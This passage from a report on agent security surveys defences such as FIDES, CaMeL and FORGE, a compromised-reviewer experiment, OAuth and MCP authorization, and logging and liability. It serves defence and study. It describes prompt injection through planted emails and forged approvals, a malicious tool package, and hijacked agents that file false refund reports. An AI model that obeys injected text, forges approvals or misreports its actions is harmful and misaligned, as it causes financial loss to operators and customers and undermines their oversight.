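4. Before a tool call, a policy checks the labels. It blocks consequential actions that the model chose after reading untrusted text, and it blocks messages to people who may not read their contents.

The model may also read the variable directly. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

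FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no. A hidden instruction can make that answer wrong, but a single yes or no can't carry a command to email the customer list to a stranger. One wrong answer may still lose the shop money, though. If the agent asks whether an email reports a broken kettle and the policy accepts "yes" as grounds for a refund, an attacker can use a hidden instruction to get a refund.

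Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. The benchmark's automatic scorer recorded three successful attacks with the policies on, but the researchers reclassified them by hand, partly because the scorer counts some attacks that a policy blocked. They also did not count actions that the policies allow, such as some Slack messages, so the zero means that no attack broke the policies.

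The policies also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent, but they made it much less useful in three of the four settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

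FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness in every area except travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some failures were by design, since many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

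### Checking each action against its history

CaMeL and FIDES change how the agent itself works. Palumbo and colleagues put their defence, FORGE, outside the agent and assume that any agent may behave maliciously. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE gathers facts about the action, its history and the authenticated identity behind it, and tests them against written rules. In simplified form, one set of rules reads:

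Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) if DependsOn(e, e′) and Tainted(e′)

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

Under these rules, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event. The last rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and secret data. If the shop's records agent opened a stranger's email and a confidential order file, then tried to send a message to an outside address, FORGE would block it even though the agent had permission for each step.

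In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that was only told not to leak data leaked it in all five attacks, but it leaked nothing with FORGE's rules enforced. The table shows results from a larger test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Each agent received the user's request again after every batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
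|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's rules, enforced by FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's own rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last two attack rates exclude attempts that FORGE blocked. The few attacks that still succeeded did so in the agent's written answer, which FORGE didn't check. The test apparently applied FIDES's rules to an ordinary agent without FIDES's system of variables, so 33.2% probably understates what the full FIDES design can do.

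FORGE's own rules allow more because they check each detail of an action, including whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient came from an acceptable source. An agent that has read a stranger's email may therefore still make a payment, as long as the account number didn't come from that email.

Stricter defences tend to complete fewer tasks, and some use more tokens or time. *CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on small models. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. The paper's own design let none through and used 17,100 tokens per task. Both completed about 29% of tasks under attack. Progent completed 40.6% but let through 676 attacks. FORGE's decisions took less than a millisecond in one customer-service test, but its own rules raised the average AgentDojo run from 5.9 to 7.7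 seconds.

Rules outside the model can also restrain users. On a benchmark of simulated airline and shop customers, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airlines and from 86.3% to 87.4% for shops. FORGE returned an explanation when it blocked a forbidden action, so the agent could correct its mistake. But the simulated customers weren't trying to cheat. Some of the airline rules depended on the reason a customer gave for cancelling, so a customer could satisfy them by lying. The shop rules used the company's own records, such as the original payment method, which a customer can't change by talking to the agent.

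FORGE enforces only the rules it has, and only on the channels it monitors. A program that opens its own network connection can bypass it. Operators can have a language model translate their written policies into formal rules, but the translation may omit a condition, so someone has to check it.

### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a system can stay safe with a compromised agent inside it. The test system had four agents: a supervisor that passed tasks along, a researcher that gathered information, a reviewer that approved or refused each task, and an executor that acted on a database of email records. Safin and colleagues ran 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones through the system three times, using a different random seed each time.

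In the protected version, the executor needed a signed permit for that particular task and approval from a separate policy check that did not use the reviewer's assessment before it could act.

The experiment simulated poisoned memory by replacing the reviewer with a program that approved everything, which put one of the system's agents entirely under the attacker's control. The executor carried out all 24 unsafe tasks without the two checks and none with them, although the reviewer still approved all 24 each time.

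The researchers then used one seed to test each check separately against an attacker who held the signing key. Signed permits alone gave no protection, because the attacker could sign their own. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task. Signatures may still stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

A second attack placed a forged approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions, even without the two checks, because the reviewer treated the forgery as suspicious. But the forgery also led the reviewer to refuse 49.1% of the safe tasks in the protected system, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded.

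The researchers added a filter, a further call to the same model, to remove claims that someone had already approved the task. Refusals of safe tasks fell to 7.4%. With the filter, the reviewer approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, or about three in 72, and the policy check stopped those too. The forged approvals were blatant, so the filter would probably do worse against subtler ones.

Every agent that used a language model ran on the same version of Gemma 4. The reviewer failed in the first attack because the researchers had replaced it, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could compromise a real one. The researchers also wrote the policies. The first policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe. The second listed permitted actions and was written without those labels, and it matched them on all 60 tasks.

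The zero therefore shows that the check enforced its policy, but not that a business could write a policy that recognises every harmful action. The second policy used only the proposed action and the data it would affect. For the shop, a false refund of £180 and a genuine one can involve the same action and affect the same data.

### When a person has to approve

A person who approves requests can look for evidence that a rule doesn't cover, such as whether a returned kettle boils water. But people who see too many requests stop examining them. Costa and colleagues warn that approval prompts can cause "confirmation fatigue" and leave people open to social engineering. Repeated requests also wore down the simulated approver in Kodathala and colleagues' trials.

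The shop can estimate how many requests an employee could handle. Suppose it receives 20 complaints a day, each complaint leads to ten tool calls, and a proper check takes three minutes:

approving every tool call: 20 × 10 × 3 minutes = 10 hours a day

approving every refund: 20 × 3 minutes = 1 hour a day

An employee who had to approve every tool call would soon start approving them without reading them. It makes more sense to have fixed rules decide routine calls and the employee review refunds, especially large ones.

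Strict rules can also create more requests for approval. Palumbo and colleagues tested a medical research system in which agents needed a new approval each session before they could consult a drug database. The rule stopped all unauthorised access but blocked 40 requests in 15 runs. Software granted the approvals in this system, but a person interrupted that often would probably start approving requests by habit.

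Requiring approval for an action helps only if the approver isn't the attacker. Asking a user to confirm an email they never requested can reveal a hidden instruction, but a dishonest customer will simply approve their own refund. An employee who reviews the refund needs evidence that the suspect agent doesn't control, as a reviewing agent would.

### Which attackers each defence stops

CaMeL and FIDES protect an honest user from hostile content. FIDES (Costa et al.) explicitly assumes that the user's messages are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planning model starts from the user's request. Neither stops a malicious user's harmful request unless a separate policy forbids it.

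| Defence | Against a malicious user | Against a compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the user can make the agent do | Limits the agent's direct actions, but not false reports |
| Isolation | Can keep users away from each other's data | Limits which files and networks the agent can reach |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Little effect without a policy aimed at users | Stop hidden text from adding forbidden actions, but not from falsifying data |
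| Policy checks | Work if the rule uses records the user can't change | Work if the harmful action breaks a rule |
| Human approval | Works if someone other than the user decides | Works if the approver has independent evidence |

Some designs rate people and agents as well as data. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou et al., 2025) gives users and agents a trust level that falls after a violation and can rise after a long record of good behaviour. This could restrain a user who keeps breaking rules. But an attacker can behave well until the rating is high enough, just as the publisher of the fake Postmark package released 15 harmless versions before the malicious one.

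The hardest case is a dishonest user who makes only requests their permissions allow, such as a spy posing as a security tester or a customer who claims a working kettle is broken. Permissions and labels can't distinguish these users from honest ones, so the operator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of the tester's contract or the kettle itself.

### Can a defence at one layer stop an attack at another?

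Chu argues that it can't. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and its communication with other agents. It then considers a defence that uses data from only one layer, and an attack that changes nothing in the data available there. In that case:

P(alert during the attack) = P(alert without an attack)

The defence may still raise an alert, but no more often than its usual rate of false alarms. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because a defence can't detect an attack that leaves no trace in anything it examines. The practical question is how often attacks leave no such trace.

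Chu defends the assumption by observing that the layers handle different kinds of data and that most defences examine only one kind. But one kind of data can affect another. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause the agent to send a refund request to a payment service. A check on refunds can then examine that request, even if it has no access to the memory.

In the reviewer experiment, for example, the attack took over the reviewer, and the policy check examined only the proposed action. The check could not detect that the reviewer was compromised, but it blocked every unsafe task. One version of Chu's claim covers blocking as well as detection, but it does not apply to this result because the attack changed the data that the check used.

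The survey's examples suggest that the assumption often fails. Chu writes that dangerous attacks frequently span several layers, and each of the survey's three model attack chains crosses at least two trust boundaries. The survey lists about three-quarters of its papers under a single combination of layer and timing, but it classifies them by main subject, so that figure doesn't show whether the attacks left traces elsewhere.

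The assumption does hold for some serious attacks. A policy check on the agent's requests would not have caught the fake Postmark package, because the package added its secret recipient inside the tool's own code. Months of clean logs also would not reveal a backdoor in a model if the trigger had not yet appeared in its input.

An operator can therefore cover several layers with one defence by placing it where different attacks have to pass. Every attempt to get a false refund ends at the payment service, whether it starts in the chat, an email, the stored notes or the records agent. If that service requires a record from the employee who inspected the kettle, it can block all of these attacks. But a thief could still collect customers' addresses through the courier's tool server, because that attack doesn't go through the payment service.

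## How can an agent prove its identity and its authority?

The shop's payment service can enforce a rule such as "one refund per order" only if it can identify which agent is making the request and whose order it concerns. Agents supply this information through credentials, which are digital proofs of identity or permission. The table separates four questions about the false £180 refund, in which a planted email made the records agent report that a working kettle was broken.

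| Question | Evidence | Answer for the false refund |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | A signature made with the payments agent's secret key | The payments agent |
| Who runs it? | The shop issued the agent's credential | The shop |
| For whom is it acting? | The credential names the customer who logged in | The customer who bought the kettle |
| May it do this now? | The state of the kettle, which no credential records | No, but the payment service can't tell |

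The first three answers are correct, and the shop still loses £180.

A signature shows only that the sender controls a particular key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, suggests that whoever issues an agent's credential also check the agent's software and the environment it runs in first. This check could reveal that the program had been tampered with. But an email that hijacks the records agent changes neither its program nor its key, so the agent would probably still pass.

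### How an agent borrows authority

A delegated credential lets an agent use part of someone's authority without knowing their password. Most designs rely on OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let an app read your calendar. The credential is an access token, a piece of data that the agent's software sends with each request. Suppose a customer asks the front-desk agent where her replacement kettle is:

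1. **Issue:** The customer logs in and gives her approval. An authorization server, the service that issues tokens, gives the front-desk agent a token to read her orders and change her delivery address.
2. **Narrowing:** The records agent only has to look up one parcel, so the front-desk agent exchanges its token for a weaker one that permits reading that order and nothing else.
3. **Expiry:** The weaker token lasts ten minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it.
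4. **Passing on:** The records agent receives the weaker token, which names the customer, the records agent and the front-desk agent that delegated the work.
5. **Revocation:** If the shop becomes suspicious, the authorization server cancels the token and alerts the services that accept it.

At each handover, the new token should satisfy two conditions:

permissions(new token) ⊆ permissions(old token)

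expiry(new token) ≤ expiry(old token)

The customer can delegate only the authority she has. She can let an agent read her order or request a refund, but she can't authorise a payment from the shop's account. The shop must separately authorise the payments agent to make that payment. If the agent treats the customer's request as permission to pay, it makes the same mistake as Hardy's compiler.

Token expiry and revocation limit different losses. A service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer may accept a revoked token until it expires or the service receives an alert, so a short lifetime limits how long a revoked token keeps working. But a hijacked agent can keep renewing its token until somebody notices the attack and revokes its access.

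Kasselman and colleagues also require the harness to keep credentials away from the model, so that planted text can't make the model reveal them. But the model can still have the harness use them, so a hijacked model can misuse the agent's permissions without seeing the credentials.

Many systems skip all this and give every agent the same service account. In the shop, the records agent could then issue refunds itself, the payment log would show one account name for all three agents, and revoking one agent's access would also cut off the other two. The Slack agents that Beede tested also relied on service accounts with overly broad permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because a key doesn't identify who is using it.

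Delegation becomes harder as the chain of agents grows. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* describes an agent that passes work to a second agent, which creates a third. Without a common method for narrowing what a token permits, each agent either reuses the original token, which permits too much, or has no token, which leaves its actions untracked.

### What the MCP rules establish

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July revision, applies OAuth to tool servers. When an agent's software contacts a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and directs the software to an authorization server, where the user usually logs in and approves access. If the agent later needs another permission, the tool server can specify which one, and the software can request a new token.

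Each token is valid for one tool server, which must reject tokens meant for any other. A dishonest courier therefore can't use the token it receives from the shop to open the shop's mailbox. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding an agent's token to another service. If the courier's tool server needs data from a warehouse, it must get its own token.

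The July revision also requires an agent's software to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes that information. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts among them.

Authorization remains optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine normally take their credentials from local settings instead. MCP's authorization rules also can't stop a malicious server from misusing the access it receives. A company could have sent a valid token to the fake Postmark package, and the package would still have copied the company's emails.

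Another gap is that OAuth records a user's consent once, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured (Dissanayaka, 2026, *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*). A Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension for businesses moves consent further from the task by letting an organisation grant access to tool servers centrally, so employees no longer approve each one.

### What an agent card establishes

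The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Under it, an agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) examines version 1.0 of the protocol, released in March 2026, and its May update. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, so it stands to gain from the gaps it finds.

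A card can carry a signature, which lets another agent confirm that the card came from the internet domain it names. With a signed card from the courier, the shop would know whose agent it was dealing with, but not whether someone had hijacked the agent since or whether to believe its reports. In TrustFork, verified labels slightly increased average harm.

A2A requires agents to check whether a caller may perform each operation, but leaves the rules to each agent's owner. An agent can pause a task to request authorization, and the request can travel back along a chain of agents until it reaches a person. The protocol doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

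A request between agents also has no field that names the action the sender wants. The receiving agent infers the action from ordinary text, so a policy check has no action name to compare with its list. AGNTCY proposes a field in which the sender declares the action in advance. The receiver could use the declaration to refuse work beyond the declared action, but never to grant the sender new rights. AGNTCY's tools can already verify an agent's identity and restrict which tools it calls, but they don't yet issue tokens tied to a single task.

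| Question | MCP authorization | Signed agent card | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | An identifier for the client software | The agent that the card describes | Whether someone has hijacked it |
| Who runs it? | Sometimes the domain behind the identifier | The domain that published the card | Whether that organisation deserves trust |
| For whom is it acting? | The user who approved access, if there is one | No answer | Keeping the user's name attached as work passes between agents |
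| May it do this now? | The permissions in the token | The permissions each skill requires | Whether this particular action is justified |

Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* tries to narrow the last gap. It proposes judging every action by the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources the task has already touched. An agent's permissions can shrink as the task goes on but never grow. Like FORGE, this approach checks an action against what came before it, but it wouldn't establish facts such as whether a kettle works.

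### Guidance at the end of 2026

The US standards agency NIST is still developing its advice on agent identity. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how a company could link that action to a person's approval. They also asked for controls against prompt injection, both direct (from malicious users) and indirect (through hostile content). Their proposed project covers agents inside a company, but not external agents from untrusted sources, such as a shopping agent that a stranger sends to a shop.

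The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has also begun a series of articles on the subject, with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. The guidelines matter whether the thief is a user or an outsider, but they don't address an agent that misuses its own token.

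*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued jointly by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI. The practices include monitoring agents, retaining evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The document says they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

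It defines incidents as significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This excludes both a hijacked records agent and an agent following a malicious user's orders. The advice to keep evidence and verify containment before restarting an agent would still help after either attack. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre deals with attackers more directly, since its advice to limit what a confused model can do applies whether the attacker is a user or an outsider.

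OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Five entries mostly concern compromised agents: goal hijacking, poisoned memory, supply-chain flaws, insecure messages between agents, and rogue agents. Three more, which are tool misuse, unexpected code execution, and abuse of identity and privileges, can start with either a malicious user or a compromised agent. The other two cover failures that spread through a system and people who trust an agent too much, so no entry is devoted to users who simply lie to an agent.

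None of these documents is legally binding in itself. In the MCP rules, "must" marks what is required to follow the protocol, and the IETF document is still a draft, which expires in January 2027. A company can make such rules binding by writing them into a contract. Some laws apply whether or not an agent is involved, such as the data-breach laws under which Meta reported the Instagram takeovers to American states.

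### Why a genuine identity can mislead an investigator

An investigator who finds a false refund usually starts with the account behind it. This leads to the account the liar used if a customer lied, but if someone hijacked the records agent, it leads to the shop's own agents and perhaps to an innocent customer. False reports on 500 orders could leave 500 customers' names in the payment log, but not the attacker's.

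Stolen tokens cause similar confusion because the server receives requests that appear legitimate. Engineers can partly fix this by tying each token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But a hijacked agent still has its own key, and its software will sign the attacker's requests. The signature proves which agent sent a request, but not who caused the agent to send it.

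Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum that a log should record. The table applies their list to the false refund.

| Item | Entry for the false refund |
|---|---|
| Agent | Payments agent |
| Person it acted for | The customer who bought the kettle |
| Service | Payment service |
| Action and decision | Refund £180, allowed |
| Time and task number | 14:02, task 731 |
| Risk status | Normal |
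| Access withdrawn, and why | None |

Every entry is accurate, but the planted email appears in none of them. The investigator can use the task number to trace the refund back to the records agent's summary only if all three agents use it. To find the email, the investigator also needs a record of what that agent read. A useful log would include the source and fingerprint of each text the agent read, the stored notes it retrieved, the messages it sent, and the versions of its model, tools and instruction files. Booth and colleagues list the tracking of prompts and data sources as one area their project might explore.

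The harness and the services should write these records, since a compromised agent might describe its own actions falsely. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their "intent" as well as their actions, but an agent's stated reason may come from the attacker's text. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace. Such logs don't help if the system never records an event, as when Varonis replaced the shared file in Dialogflow.

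Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because copies of every email and chat would be worth stealing. A fingerprint lets the shop confirm which email the agent read without making another copy, as long as the shop keeps the original.

### Who should answer for the harm?

Even with a complete log of how the shop lost £180, people would still disagree about who should bear the loss. One approach starts with the user who gave the agent its authority. Dissanayaka compares the agent to a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interest, and wants every action to trace back to permission the user gave. This works well when a customer lies to get a refund, but it is much less fair to someone who let an agent read their email and lost money because a stranger's message hijacked the agent.

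The operator is arguably responsible because it chose the agent's tools, set the £200 limit and could have inspected the kettle. A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so the ruling doesn't settle who should pay after an attack.

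Operators can argue that they cannot inspect a closed model or repair another company's platform. Only Google could fix the shared environment in Dialogflow, so an operator harmed by that flaw would have had a strong argument against Google. The argument is weaker for an ordinary prompt injection, because vendors publish their models' failure rates and the operator decides how much money a fooled agent can spend.

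Meta blamed separate code, rather than its AI assistant, for the Instagram takeovers. That distinction made little difference to the victims, because Meta ran both. If different companies had supplied the model, the harness and the account-recovery service, each could have blamed the others.

It seems fairest for the operator to compensate an innocent customer first and then recover the money from any supplier at fault. The customer can't tell which component failed, while the operator has the logs and the contracts. The operator would still bear the loss if a contract excluded the supplier's liability, or if the culprit had disappeared, as the publisher of a malicious package might.

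Victims currently have little official guidance. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves them dangerously exposed. The October practices tell organisations to coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't use them to demand an explanation or a payment.
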